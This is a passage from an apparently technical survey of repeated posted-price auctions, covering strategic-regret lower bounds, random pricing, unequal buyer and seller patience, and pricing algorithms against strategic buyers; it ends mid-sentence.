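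### Is full value too demanding a benchmark?

A seller that starts out not knowing the buyer might object that it can't be expected to earn the full value in every round. That objection would be fair in a single sale, where the loss of 1/12 comes entirely from not knowing the buyer.

In a repeated game, however, a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value at the start can come very close to the benchmark against other buyers. Over a million rounds, Kleinberg and Leighton's search loses 3 against a truthful buyer with a value of 1/2. Drutsa showed that the loss also stays small against a strategic buyer with a fixed discount factor below 1. Against a patient strategic buyer, the seller loses at least 83,333 if the buyer's value is whichever of 1/4 and 1/2 is worse for the seller. The seller starts with the same ignorance and faces the same benchmark in all three cases, so neither the ignorance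 nor the benchmark can explain the difference.

Lowering the benchmark does not solve the problem either. Suppose the seller only wants to collect some fixed share s of the buyer's value, whatever that value is. Amin and colleagues remark that this is impossible, and the single sale shows why. Write u(b) for the surplus of a buyer with value b. A buyer with value 2b could copy them, getting twice the benefit from the same goods for the same payment, so

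u(2b) ≥ 2·u(b) + m(b) ≥ 2·u(b) + s·b.

The surplus, as a fraction of the buyer's value, therefore rises by at least s/2 each time the value doubles. After k doublings, the buyer keeps at least k·s/2 of the value. The seller takes a fraction s, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so s ≤ 2/(k + 2).

If the buyer's possible values range over one doubling, from 1/4 to 1/2, the seller can guarantee at most a two-thirds share, which matches the loss of a third above. With nineteen doublings, from about two millionths to 1, the limit falls below 10%. As the lowest possible value approaches zero, so does the share that the seller can guarantee.

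A seller who knows that the value is not too small can do better. If v is at least 1/4, charging 1/4 in every round secures at least a quarter of the buyer's value. The objection is right that a seller can earn substantial revenue even when the loss is proportional to T. But this seller earns that revenue without learning anything, so the objection does not show that learning helps.

### Which buyers and sellers does the theorem cover?

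The theorem concerns the worst value for each algorithm. Nedelec and colleagues state it for buyers who draw a fresh value each round, with the Myerson price as the benchmark. But as Mohri and Muñoz Medina note, the proof uses only distributions that put all their weight on one value, so it does not imply that the seller loses heavily under every distribution. If the buyer's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller who happens to charge 1/2 in every round has no strategic regret.

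A similar bound holds on average, not just in the worst case. If the buyer's fixed value is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1/2, the seller's average loss is at least T_γ/24, even if the seller knows these odds.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, found that averaging makes a much bigger difference in other games. They study repeated games in which a leader commits to a policy, a follower with private information responds, and both discount the future equally. In randomly generated games, the leader can very probably raise its average payoff by learning, especially if there are many possible types of follower. They call pricing an "anomaly" because even a seller who knows the distribution of values cannot earn more on average than by charging the Myerson price throughout.

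Nedelec and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that the seller "cannot learn the monopoly price quickly enough" (the monopoly price is another name for the Myerson price). This is a little misleading, because the loss arises from the buyer's answers changing once they affect prices. The proof doesn't involve speed or sample sizes.

The theorem also assumes that the buyer knows the algorithm, but it does not require a patient buyer to find the best possible strategy. The proof for γ = 1 needs only that a buyer with a value of 1/2 does at least as well as they would by copying a buyer with a value of 1/4, and that the buyer with a value of 1/4 does not lose money overall. The bound does not cover buyers who know nothing about the algorithm and respond by trial and error, and it does not directly cover sellers who cannot commit to an algorithm.

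Researchers disagree about how patient real buyers are. Unlike Amin and colleagues, Nedelec and colleagues see no particular difference in online advertising between how much buyers and sellers care about the future. The answer depends partly on the period over which the seller hopes to learn. Suppose an advertiser discounts by 1% a day and the seller doesn't discount. Over a single day of auctions, T_γ is more than 99% of T, so the loss the theorem guarantees is almost as large as it would be if the advertiser didn't discount either. Over ten years, T_γ is less than 3% of T, so the guaranteed loss per round is less than a thirtieth of what it is over a single day.

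## How large is the smallest possible loss, and what causes it?

Amin and colleagues proved that a patient buyer can cost the seller at least T/12. The true minimum is more than four times as large. It arises because the seller has to trade off the sales it gives up if the buyer's value is low against the surplus it leaves the buyer if the value is high. Zuo proves the theorem by weighing these two losses against each other.

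### Lost sales and information rent

Suppose the buyer's value is either L or H, with L below H. For any pricing algorithm, let q be the share of rounds in which a buyer with value L gets the good, weighting each round by the buyer's discount weight.

A buyer with value L never pays more in total than the goods are worth to them. The seller therefore loses at least L in every round without a sale. Since no discount weight exceeds 1, the total loss is at least

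T_γ·L·(1 − q).

A buyer with value H could copy this buyer, as in the previous section. Each unit is worth H − L more to them, so copying brings a surplus of at least

T_γ·(H − L)·q.

The seller has to leave the high-value buyer at least this much surplus, and the seller loses at least that much. Economists call this surplus an information rent because the buyer earns it by knowing something the seller does not.

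Selling more often to the low-value buyer reduces the first loss and raises the second. If neither loss exceeds R, then R/L is at least T_γ·(1 − q) and R/(H − L) is at least T_γ·q. Adding the two removes q:

R/L + R/(H − L) ≥ T_γ, so R ≥ T_γ·L(H − L)/H.

With L = 1/2 and H = 1, the seller loses at least T_γ/4 on one of the two buyers. Even Amin and colleagues' values of 1/4 and 1/2 give T_γ/8 instead of T_γ/12, because the two single-sale losses in their argument add up to at least 1/4, so one is at least 1/8.

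The same bound holds when the seller can offer a menu of quantities between 0 and 1, each with its own price, as in Zuo's model. A quantity of one half might mean half of a divisible good, a 50% chance of delivery or a basic level of service. With a menu, the seller can give the low-value buyer part of the good where a posted price would give them nothing. The proof still applies because it allows for fractional quantities, which q includes.

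The buyer needs the right to walk away at any time, because otherwise a patient seller could profit from an impatient buyer by lending them money. A buyer with discount factor γ = 0.9 would take 1 in the first round in exchange for repaying about 34,000 in the hundredth. Zuo rules out such loans by letting the buyer leave before the repayment is due.

### The best test in the hundred-round game

In the hundred-round game with possible values of 0.4 and 0.8, and no discounting, the bound is 100 × 0.4 × 0.4/0.8 = 20. The table shows the seller's losses when the opening test lasts k rounds and the test price is the highest that a buyer with a value of 0.8 will accept:

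| Test rounds (k) | Highest workable test price | Loss if the value is 0.4 | Loss if the value is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no test | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 4 | 36 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 0.76 | 36 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 40 | 0 |

The losses are 0.4·k and 0.4·(100 − k), which are equal at k = 50. A fifty-round test at 0.6 loses 20 against either buyer. This matches the bound, so no algorithm has a smaller worst-case loss.

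With this test the seller learns the buyer's value from the first answer, but earns nothing extra from knowing it. The seller could instead toss a coin before the first round and charge either 0.4 or 0.8 in every round. A buyer with a value of 0.4 would then pay a total of 40 or nothing, for an average of 20. A buyer with a value of 0.8 would pay 40 or 80, for an average of 60. The two buyers pay these same amounts under the test.

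### When the value can be anything between 0 and 1

With two possible values, the unavoidable loss is at most T_γ/4, because L(H − L)/H is largest at L = H/2, where it equals H/4. With more possible values the loss is greater, because a buyer can imitate any buyer with a lower value, and the rents from doing so add up.

In the single sale from the previous section, a buyer with value v gets the unit with probability x(v), pays m(v) on average and keeps a surplus of u(v) = v·x(v) − m(v). Copying a buyer with a slightly lower value b gives them that buyer's surplus plus (v − b)·x(b). Climbing from 0 to v in small steps therefore adds up to a surplus of at least ∫₀^v x(b) db, and the seller's loss is

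v − m(v) = v·(1 − x(v)) + u(v) ≥ v·(1 − x(v)) + ∫₀^v x(b) db.

The first term is lost sales and the second is information rent. A seller can always achieve equality by drawing a random price that is at most v with probability x(v). Hartline (2026) notes in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that a seller with one unit and one buyer therefore loses nothing by using only random posted prices.

Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, found the random price that minimizes the largest possible loss. For values between 0 and 1, that loss is 1/e, or about 0.368.

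The seller draws a price between 1/e and 1 with density 1/p. In practice, it can pick a number z evenly between 0 and 1 and charge e^(z−1). Lower prices are more likely than higher ones, in inverse proportion to the price, so equal small ranges of prices contribute equally to revenue. A buyer with a value v of at least 1/e pays on average

∫ p·(1/p) dp from 1/e to v = v − 1/e.

The seller loses exactly 1/e on every such buyer. A buyer with a lower value v never buys, so the seller loses v. Bergemann and Schlag accept this loss because it is less than 1/e.

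| Buyer's value | Chance of a sale | Average revenue | Loss from lost sales | Information rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 |

As the buyer's value rises from 1/e, the total loss stays the same while its cause shifts from lost sales to rent. Without randomness, the seller's best price is 1/2, which loses 1/2 on a buyer with a value of 1 and almost 1/2 on a buyer with a value just below 1/2.

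To show that no other method does better, Hartline's version of the proof picks the buyer's value at random too. The value is at least p with probability 1/(e·p), for every p between 1/e and 1. This is an equal-revenue distribution, so called because every price in the range earns the same average amount:

p × 1/(e·p) = 1/e.

A price of 0.5, for example, sells about 74% of the time, and a price of 1 sells about 37% of the time. Prices outside the range earn less. Random prices only average over these possibilities, so no seller can earn more than 1/e on average. The buyer's average value, however, is

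1/e + ∫ 1/(e·p) dp from 1/e to 1 = 2/e.

The average loss is therefore at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e, so the loss is at least 1/e for some value.

### From one sale to the whole game

Strategic regret is at least T_γ times the loss in Amin and colleagues' single sale. Replacing their single-sale bound of 1/12 with the exact minimum of 1/e is a one-line calculation: for every algorithm there is a value v for which

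strategic regret ≥ T_γ/e.

This raises the guaranteed loss from 53 to about 233 over 1,000 rounds with a buyer whose γ = 0.999, and from 83,333 to 367,879 over a million rounds with a buyer who doesn't discount.

When neither side discounts, the seller can achieve this minimum without learning anything, by drawing one price with density 1/p before the first round and charging it in all T rounds. The buyer then has no reason to answer untruthfully, so the seller's expected loss is T/e if v is at least 1/e, and less if v is lower. The same argument gives an exact minimum of T_γ/e when both sides discount at the same rate. When only the buyer discounts, T_γ/e is still a lower bound, but a seller who never changes the price can lose as much as T/e.

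Drawing one price for the whole game is risky, because a buyer with a value of 0.8 faces a price above 0.8 about 22% of the time and then never buys. Drawing a new price each round has the same average loss and makes total revenue far more predictable.

The seller doesn't even need randomness. *Intertemporal Pricing Under Minimax Regret* (Caldentey, Liu and Lobel, 2016) studies a shop whose customers arrive during a selling season and decide when to buy. Its seller varies the price over time, whereas Bergemann and Schlag's seller draws its price from a probability distribution.

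The same idea works in the repeated game without discounting. Suppose the seller announces in advance that the price in round t will be e^(t/T − 1), whatever the buyer does. Over 1,000 rounds, the price climbs from 0.368 to 1, rising by about 0.1% each round. A buyer with a value of 0.8 buys in the first 776 rounds and pays about 432 in total, so the seller loses 368. For any value and any number of rounds, the loss is at most T/e + 1.

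Ignoring the buyer's answers greatly increases the seller's loss if the buyer is truthful. If that buyer has a value of 1/2, the random fixed price loses 367,879 on average over a million rounds, compared with 3 for Kleinberg and Leighton's search. Still, Caldentey and colleagues found that to limit its largest loss, a seller who can't tell whether its customers plan ahead should price as if they all do. That holds here too, since the random fixed price loses the same amount whether the buyer is truthful or plans ahead.

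### A seller that learns and earns no more

Some optimal algorithms do use the buyer's answers. The fifty-round test in the earlier example was optimal when the buyer had one of two possible values, and it revealed which one. *New Mechanism for Repeated Posted Price Auction Without Discounting* (Kalinin, 2018) presents an algorithm that tracks a value that could be any positive number. It's designed for a game that never ends, in which both sides care only about their average gain per round.

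The seller first chooses how often a buyer with each value should get the good. This is the same function x(v) as in the single sale, and R(v) = ∫₀^v x(b) db is the rent that goes with it. In each round, the seller then uses its current estimate w of the buyer's value to choose among three kinds of price:

- With probability 1 − x(w), it charges a random price above w. If the buyer accepts, the estimate rises to that price.
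- With probability R(w)/w, it gives the unit away.
- Otherwise, it charges w. If the buyer refuses, the estimate falls.

The buyer receives the information rent as free units, which become more frequent as the estimate rises. This gives the buyer a reason to reveal a high value. The checks at w discourage exaggeration, because a buyer who has pushed the estimate above their true value must either overpay or let it fall again. Kalinin argues that answering truthfully is the buyer's best strategy on average.

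Once the estimate reaches v, the seller earns v with probability x(v) − R(v)/v. Its average revenue is therefore v·x(v) − R(v), which is what it would get from a random fixed price with the same chances of a sale. With the chances in the table above and a value of 0.8, the seller would charge more than 0.8 in 22% of rounds, give the unit away in 24% and charge 0.8 in 54%. It would earn 0.43 per round, the same as a seller who knows nothing about the value, even though it would know the value almost perfectly.

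### What it helps to know beforehand

Knowledge that doesn't come from the buyer's answers can reduce the loss. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2023), in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, give the smallest possible single-sale loss for a seller who knows that the value lies between a and b. It is

- b/e, if a is at most b/e;
- a·ln(b/a), if a is larger.

Multiplying by T gives the smallest loss over T rounds without discounting, by the same reduction as before. A lower limit on the value reduces this loss only if it exceeds b/e, because the best random price never goes below b/e. If the value can be anything between 0.4 and 0.8, the minimum loss over a hundred rounds is 27.7, compared with 20 if only the two end values are possible. If the value can be anything between 0.7 and 0.8, the minimum is 9.3.

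Hartline objects to judging prices by their largest loss when the seller has little idea of the scale of the buyer's value. That measure depends mostly on buyers with high values, since they have the most to lose the seller, and the best price under it may earn nothing from anyone else. He prefers to guarantee the seller a fixed share of the buyer's value. The largest share possible is

1/(1 + ln(b/a)).

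The seller achieves it by charging the price *a* with this probability and otherwise drawing a higher price, again with density proportional to 1/p. For values between 0.4 and 0.8, the share is 59%. Over a hundred rounds, this seller loses up to 32.7, which is 5 more than the minimum, but collects 23.6 on average from a buyer with a value of 0.4, compared with 12.3 for the seller who minimises the largest loss.

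Learning doesn't help the seller guarantee a share of the buyer's value either. When neither side discounts, the reduction to a single sale preserves that share, so no algorithm can guarantee a larger one than the best random fixed price. For the previous section's range of nineteen doublings, the exact limit is 7%, a little below the earlier bound of just under 10%.

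## What can the seller earn if it already knows the distribution of values?

The seller in the previous section knew at most the range in which the buyer's value lay, but many sellers know more. An ad exchange that has dealt with thousands of advertisers may know fairly well how their values are distributed, even if it can't tell where a new advertiser falls. Suppose the buyer's value is drawn from a distribution the seller knows and stays the same in every round. Devanur, Peres and Sivan call this the fishmonger's problem in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014), after a fish seller whose only customer enjoys a fresh fish every day.

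The fishmonger can charge the Myerson price every day, or start there and adjust, raising the price after a purchase and lowering it after a refusal. Vanunts and Drutsa proved that if both sides are equally patient, no pricing algorithm earns more on average than charging the Myerson price every day.

### Every pricing rule is a mixture of fixed prices

Suppose the buyer and seller both give round t the weight γ_t, and let T_γ be the sum of these weights. For a fixed pricing algorithm, each path through the tree gives the buyer a discounted quantity Q = Σ γ_t·a_t in return for a discounted payment R = Σ γ_t·a_t·p_t. A buyer with value v who takes that path earns a surplus of Q·v − R.

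This surplus is a straight line in v with slope Q. The buyer takes whichever path has the highest line at their own value, so the best surplus S(v) follows the upper edge of all the lines. This makes S convex, meaning its slope never falls as v rises. The slope at v is the quantity a buyer with value v buys, so buyers with higher values buy at least as much.

In a finite game the curve is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks v_1 < v_2 < … < v_k. At the kink v_j the buyer switches from a path with quantity Q_(j−1) and payment R_(j−1) to one with quantity Q_j and payment R_j. A buyer whose value is exactly v_j finds the two equally good:

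Q_j·v_j − R_j = Q_(j−1)·v_j − R_(j−1), so R_j − R_(j−1) = v_j·(Q_j − Q_(j−1)).

The extra units cost v_j each, as if the seller had offered them at a fixed price of v_j. Everyone with a value of at least v_j buys them, and a buyer with a value of zero pays nothing. The seller's expected revenue is therefore

Σ v_j·Pr(v ≥ v_j)·(Q_j − Q_(j−1)), summed over j = 1, …, k.

Each step in quantity earns a price times its probability of sale. No price does better on that score than the Myerson price p_M, and the steps add up to at most T_γ. Hence

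expected revenue ≤ T_γ·p_M·Pr(v ≥ p_M),

which is exactly what the seller earns by charging p_M throughout. Vanunts and Drutsa write the sum as an integral, which also covers games that never end.

The hundred-round test from earlier shows the mixture at work. The test price is 0.44 for ten rounds, and the price drops to 0.4 if the buyer refuses throughout. This time the value can be anything between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Buyers with values below 0.4 never buy. Those between 0.4 and 0.8 sit out the test and then buy 90 units for 36, and those above 0.8 buy all 100 for 44. The last ten units cost 8 more, or 0.8 each, so the seller earns what it would get from 90 units at a fixed price of 0.4 and ten at a fixed price of 0.8:

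90 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 23.2.

Charging 0.5 for all hundred units earns 25. A longer test or a different test price changes the mixture of prices, but a mixture can't earn more than the best single price in it.

The proof needs equal patience at one point. The same R has to be both the buyer's discounted payment and the seller's discounted revenue.

### A second route to linear regret

With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no discounting, the best price is 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. The average value is 1/2. Every algorithm therefore has an average strategic regret of at least

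T/2 − T/4 = T/4,

and at least one value must cost the seller that much. Amin and colleagues reached linear regret by finding one bad value for each algorithm. Here the loss is an average over all buyers, and it remains even though the seller knows the distribution. Half of it comes from buyers with values below 1/2, who never buy, and the other half is the information rent of buyers with values above 1/2.

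The same subtraction works for any distribution. The unavoidable loss per round is the average value minus what the Myerson price earns:

| Distribution of values | Average value | Best price earns | Average loss per round is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 1/4 or 1/2, equally likely | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
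| Equal-revenue distribution from 1/e to 1 | 0.736 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

For the two values 1/4 and 1/2, this gives an average loss of T/8, three times the T/24 that followed from Amin and colleagues' argument. The equal-revenue distribution gives T/e, the exact minimum from the previous section, so no distribution can force a larger loss. If only the buyer discounts, the bounds hold with T_γ in place of T.

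These losses are measured against a seller that can see each buyer's value. The benchmark could instead be the revenue from the Myerson price, as it is when the buyer's value changes every round. Over 1,000 rounds with evenly spread values, that benchmark is 250. A seller that charges 1/2 in every round collects 500 from half of all buyers and nothing from the rest, so it averages 250 and has zero regret without using anything it learns. Against the first benchmark, the same seller loses half of the average value in every round. Whichever benchmark is used, watching the buyer's answers doesn't raise the seller's average revenue.

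### Earlier versions of the theorem

Economists knew the result long before anyone stated it for ad exchanges. Vanunts and Drutsa call it "folklore wisdom" in the 2019 version of *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Different Patience of the Seller*, and they credit Devanur, Peres and Sivan with the form used here. Zuo calls it "false dynamics", a name from a 2015 book by Tilman Börgers, because the best mechanism for many rounds is the best mechanism for one round. Albert and colleagues call it the "No Learning Theorem" and trace it back at least to David Baron and David Besanko in 1984.

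Baron and Besanko studied regulation rather than pricing. In their model, a regulator deals over two periods with a firm that knows more about its own costs than the regulator does. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) summarises the result in a similar model. If the firm's efficiency never changes, both sides discount the future at the same rate and the regulator can commit, the regulator offers the best one-period scheme in both periods. Under a standard condition on the distribution, firms with different efficiencies choose different costs under that scheme, so the regulator knows the firm's efficiency exactly after the first period, but it still does best by committing in advance not to use that information.

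Nancy Stokey's 1979 theorem is about a good the buyer wants only once, such as a durable appliance. The seller announces a whole path of prices, and the buyer decides when to buy, if at all. The best path, as described in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Stochastic Values* (Deb, 2011), keeps the price at the Myerson price forever. Anyone willing to pay that price buys at once, and the seller makes no later sales. Cutting the price later would attract some of the remaining buyers but would also give the early ones a reason to wait.

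The proof above also covers this case. With a common discount rate, a unit that arrives later counts as a fraction of a unit today, so waiting amounts to buying a smaller quantity. *When is Inducing Self-Selection Sub-optimal for a Monopolist* similarly extends Stokey's result to sellers who offer different quantities or qualities instead of different dates, though only under further conditions on costs and preferences. Stokey's result can fail for a seller with two products, who sometimes earns more by offering a choice between both products now and one of them later, as Rochet and Thanassoulis show in *Intertemporal price discrimination with two products*.

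Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian's *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2005) came closest to the modern setting. It concerns merchants who can recognise returning customers online. In its simplest model, customers plan ahead, their values stay constant and the merchant can commit to a pricing policy, and the merchant gains nothing by making prices depend on past purchases.

These results assume a private value that never changes, a seller who can commit, and a discount rate common to buyer and seller. Those are the essential features of the game in which a buyer wants a unit every round and answers one posted price at a time, though none of the results covers exactly that game.

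### Paying for everything at once

A constant price is optimal, and so is a rule that Vanunts and Drutsa call the "big deal". The seller's first price is T_γ·p_M, with the first round's weight set to 1. If the buyer accepts, every later round is free. If the buyer refuses, later prices are high enough that the buyer gains nothing by waiting.

With evenly spread values and 1,000 undiscounted rounds, the opening price is 500. A buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts because the goods are worth 800 to them in total, while a buyer with a value of 0.4 refuses because the goods are worth only 400. Every buyer gets the same goods and pays the same total as under a constant price of 1/2.

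After a refusal, the seller only needs to charge p_M from then on, because a buyer with a value above p_M who refuses the deal still pays the same average price but misses the first unit.

Other optimal rules spread the payment over several rounds. The seller can move payments earlier but not later, because the buyer is free to stop. If the first 500 units were free and the other 500 cost 1 each, almost every buyer would take the free units and leave.

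### A seller in a hurry

The big deal starts to matter when the seller is less patient than the buyer. Suppose the game never ends, the seller's discount factor is γ_S = 0.9 and the buyer's is γ_B = 0.95. The total weights are then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for the seller and 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 for the buyer. With evenly spread values, a constant price of 1/2 earns the seller 10 × 1/4 = 2.5.

To the buyer, paying 1/2 in every round is as costly as paying 10 at once. A seller who offers the big deal at 10 therefore still sells to half of all buyers, and it receives all the money in the first round, before any discounting. It earns 5 on average, twice as much as before. In general the gain is a factor of

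(1 − γ_S)/(1 − γ_B),

which grows without limit as the buyer's discount factor approaches 1.

No algorithm can do better. The buyer's choices don't depend on how the seller discounts, so replacing the seller's weights with the buyer's larger ones could only increase the seller's revenue. Both sides would then be equally patient, and the theorem would limit the revenue to 20 × 1/4 = 5.

The seller gains here because the buyer pays in the first round for goods it receives later. The seller learns whether the buyer's value is above 1/2 but doesn't use this information, since everything after the first round is free anyway.

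Vanunts and Drutsa suggest that unequal discount factors can also arise from unequal information. In their example, an advertising platform sells views of its pages to an advertiser until the visitor leaves. The platform may know more about the visitor and so can better predict how long they will stay. Suppose the true chance of another view is always 0.9, but the advertiser believes it is 0.95. An advertiser who values each view at 0.8 pays 10 for an expected 20 views, worth 16. On average they get 10 views, worth 8, so they lose 2, and the seller's extra revenue comes from their mistake.

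### Why a patient seller can't simply lend

If the buyer is the impatient one, the seller profits by lending to the buyer instead. In return for 1 in the first round, the buyer will promise to pay almost 1/γ^(T−1) in the last. This is the loan described in the previous section, an example Zuo credits to Börgers.

With γ = 0.9, that comes to more than a billion in a 200-round game. The seller's profit grows without limit as the game gets longer, and it doesn't depend on the goods or the buyer's value. If a model allowed this contract, it wouldn't matter which pricing algorithm was best.

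Such loans are impossible because the buyer has the right to leave. Zuo formalizes this right as periodic individual rationality, which requires that in every round, a buyer who has reported their value truthfully does at least as well by continuing as by dropping out. In a posted-price game, the buyer's right to refuse any price has the same effect.

The big deal still works under this condition because the buyer pays before receiving the goods. The seller is committed to delivering them, but nothing would make the buyer keep paying if the goods came first.

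### A patient seller with an impatient buyer

A patient seller can still make a smaller loan by offering an early discount, which the buyer repays by accepting higher prices later. Suppose γ_S = 0.9, γ_B = 0.2, the game never ends and values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the seller can change its price only once, after the first round, a short calculation shows that it should open at 0.568, then charge 0.647 forever if the buyer accepts and 0.329 forever if the buyer refuses.

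| Buyer's value | Best response | Seller's discounted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.329 | Never buys | 0 |
| 0.329 to 0.647 | Refuses once, then always buys at 0.329 | 2.96 |
| Above 0.647 | Always buys | 6.39 |

The seller earns 3.20 on average, 28% more than the 2.5 it would earn from a constant price of 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.6 refuses the opening price even though it is below their value, but a buyer with a value of 0.7 accepts and pays more from then on.

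The buyer with the higher value could also refuse once and save about 0.32 in every later round. Those rounds have a total weight of only 0.25 for the buyer, so the saving is worth 0.08, and a first-round discount of 0.08 is enough to make up for it. For the seller, the later rounds have a total weight of 9, so the higher price brings in an extra 2.87.

Write H(p) for p·Pr(v ≥ p), and let s and b be the seller's and buyer's total weights on the rounds after the first. If v_1 is the price after a refusal and v_2 the price after an acceptance, a rule of this form earns

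H(v_2) + s·H(v_1) + (s − b)·(v_2 − v_1)·Pr(v ≥ v_2).

The first two terms can't exceed what the Myerson price earns, and the third is the profit on the loan. In this example the first two terms come to about 2.2 and the third adds about 1.0. With equal patience, s equals b and the third term disappears, so the seller does best by setting both v_1 and v_2 to the Myerson price.

Longer trees are harder to optimise. A game of T rounds has 2^T − 1 prices, or more than a million for 20 rounds. The slope of revenue also jumps wherever a price change makes a path start or stop attracting buyers. Vanunts and Drutsa avoid these jumps by choosing the values at which buyers switch paths and working out the prices from those. Revenue is then a smooth function, and standard numerical methods can search for its maximum, for which there is generally no formula.

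For long games they let the price change only in the first few rounds. In games that never end, with evenly spread values, even a single price change raised revenue considerably:

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Gain over the Myerson price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | more than 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | more than 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | more than 10% |

Allowing more price changes raised revenue further, but the increases soon levelled off. As the buyer's and seller's discount factors approached each other, the best prices converged to the Myerson price and the gain from changing prices vanished.

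Under the seller's best pricing rule for a three-round game with γ_S = 0.8 and γ_B above about 0.54, a buyer who refuses the first price and accepts the second faces a third price higher than the first. A seller trying only to locate the buyer's value would have no reason to ask that price.

A seller gains the most when it doesn't discount future revenue. If the buyer's discount factor is fixed below 1, the seller's average revenue in a long game can approach the buyer's full value. For evenly spread values, that is twice what the Myerson price earns. The algorithms that achieve this don't need to know the distribution.

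### How much does the seller have to know?

The numerically optimal rules depend on the buyer's discount factor, which the seller can only estimate. Vanunts and Drutsa tested the effect of a wrong estimate in a five-round game with γ_S = 0.5. An error of 0.02 cost the seller less than 1% of the best possible revenue. An error of 0.1 usually cost less than 3% if the buyer's discount factor was at most 0.4.

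An impatient seller who offers the big deal needs to know only a lower limit on the buyer's patience. In the example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's factor is at least 0.92. It can charge 12.5 × 1/2 = 6.25 in the first round, and at least half of all buyers will accept. It therefore earns at least 3.1, compared with 2.5 from a constant price. Burkett and Woodward (2024) study a related problem where the seller of a durable good faces a buyer with one of many possible discount rates. They derive conditions under which the seller can ignore this uncertainty and still do best by selling at once.

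The distribution of values may be harder to obtain. Vanunts and Drutsa argue that internet companies can estimate it from their large records of past bids. The reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published their paper, objected that those bids are strategic, so the seller may not be able to recover the true values from them. Suppose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 but past buyers all bid half their value. The recorded bids are then evenly spread between 0 and 1/2, and a seller who mistakes them for values would set a price of 1/4. That price earns 0.1875 per round, a quarter less than the true Myerson price would earn.

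## How can posted prices work against a less patient buyer?

A buyer makes a false refusal when it rejects a price below its value. A seller that cares more about later rounds than the buyer does can make false refusals unprofitable by using a pricing rule under which the buyer loses more from each one now than it can save later, after discounting.

### How long must a refused price stay in place?

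The most direct method is to repeat a refused price. Suppose the price is 0.1 below the buyer's value, so the buyer gains 0.1 in each round by accepting. The seller lowers the price only after the buyer has refused it r times in a row. Refusing costs the buyer 0.1 in each of those r rounds, and the lower prices that follow bring at most 0.5 more per round than accepting would have.

In a game that never ends, the first r rounds have a total weight of (1 − γ^r)/(1 − γ) and all later rounds have a total weight of γ^r/(1 − γ). Refusing doesn't pay if

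0.1·(1 − γ^r) ≥ 0.5·γ^r, which means γ^r ≤ 1/6.

This calculation assumes that an accepted price stays where it is. A seller that learns will raise the price after an acceptance, perhaps all the way to the buyer's value. An honest acceptance may then be worth only 0.1 once, while lying can bring 0.6 in every later round. The condition becomes 0.1 ≥ 0.6·γ^r/(1 − γ), or γ^r ≤ (1 − γ)/6, and the seller needs many more repeats:

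| Buyer's discount factor | Effective horizon (T_γ) | Repeats needed if an accepted price stays fixed | Repeats needed if it may rise to the buyer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 179 | 637 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,791 | 8,696 |

A seller that underestimates the buyer's patience gets little protection. If the seller repeats refused prices 18 times and the buyer's discount factor is 0.99, refusing costs the buyer about 1.7 but can gain it more than 40.

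Repeating prices is also expensive for the seller. If a buyer's value really is below the price, the seller sells nothing for all r rounds. This loss becomes negligible in a long game if r stays fixed. But a buyer who doesn't discount at all loses 0.1·r by refusing and can gain up to 0.5·(T − r) later, so r has to be at least five sixths of the game to deter a false refusal.

### Lowering the price in small steps

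In the Monotone algorithm of Amin and colleagues, the seller opens at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a factor β, slightly below 1, after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts a price, the seller keeps offering it. The cuts are so small that it is hardly worth the buyer waiting for the next one.

At a price p, one more refusal costs the buyer v − p now and saves (1 − β)·p in every later round. In a long game those later rounds have a total weight of T_γ − 1, so the buyer accepts as soon as

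p ≤ v / (1 + (1 − β)·(T_γ − 1)).

Smaller cuts bring this price closer to v, but the seller then needs more rounds to lower the price from 1 and sells nothing in the meantime. Amin and colleagues set β = √T/(1 + √T), which doesn't require knowing γ, and proved that the loss is at most of order T_γ·√T.

Over a million rounds, each price cut is about 0.1%. A truthful buyer with a value of 0.8 refuses 224 times, and the seller loses about 770 in total. A strategic buyer with γ = 0.99 keeps refusing for another 94 rounds, until the price reaches 0.728, and the seller loses about 72,500. With γ = 0.999, the buyer waits for a price of 0.40, and the seller loses about 400,000, or half of what it could have earned.

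Mohri and Muñoz Medina found that a seller who knows γ can reduce the loss to order √(T_γ·T) by making each cut about 1/√(T·T_γ). In the example with γ = 0.99, the loss falls from 72,500 to about 9,700.

They also proved that no rule of this kind, which only lowers its price until the first acceptance, can guarantee a loss smaller than order √T, even against truthful buyers. If the seller lowers the price from 1 to 1/2 in n equal cuts, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere in between, then on average the buyer refuses about n/2 prices and pays about 1/(4n) less than their value in every remaining round. The seller loses order n on the refusals and order T/n on the purchases. The total is smallest when n is of order √T, which makes the loss of order √T as well.

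### Combining a fast search with penalties

Kleinberg and Leighton's phased search closes in on the value much faster, but a strategic buyer can easily mislead it. Mohri and Muñoz Medina made it safer by offering every refused price for r rounds before the search moves on. The buyer then refuses a price p falsely only if

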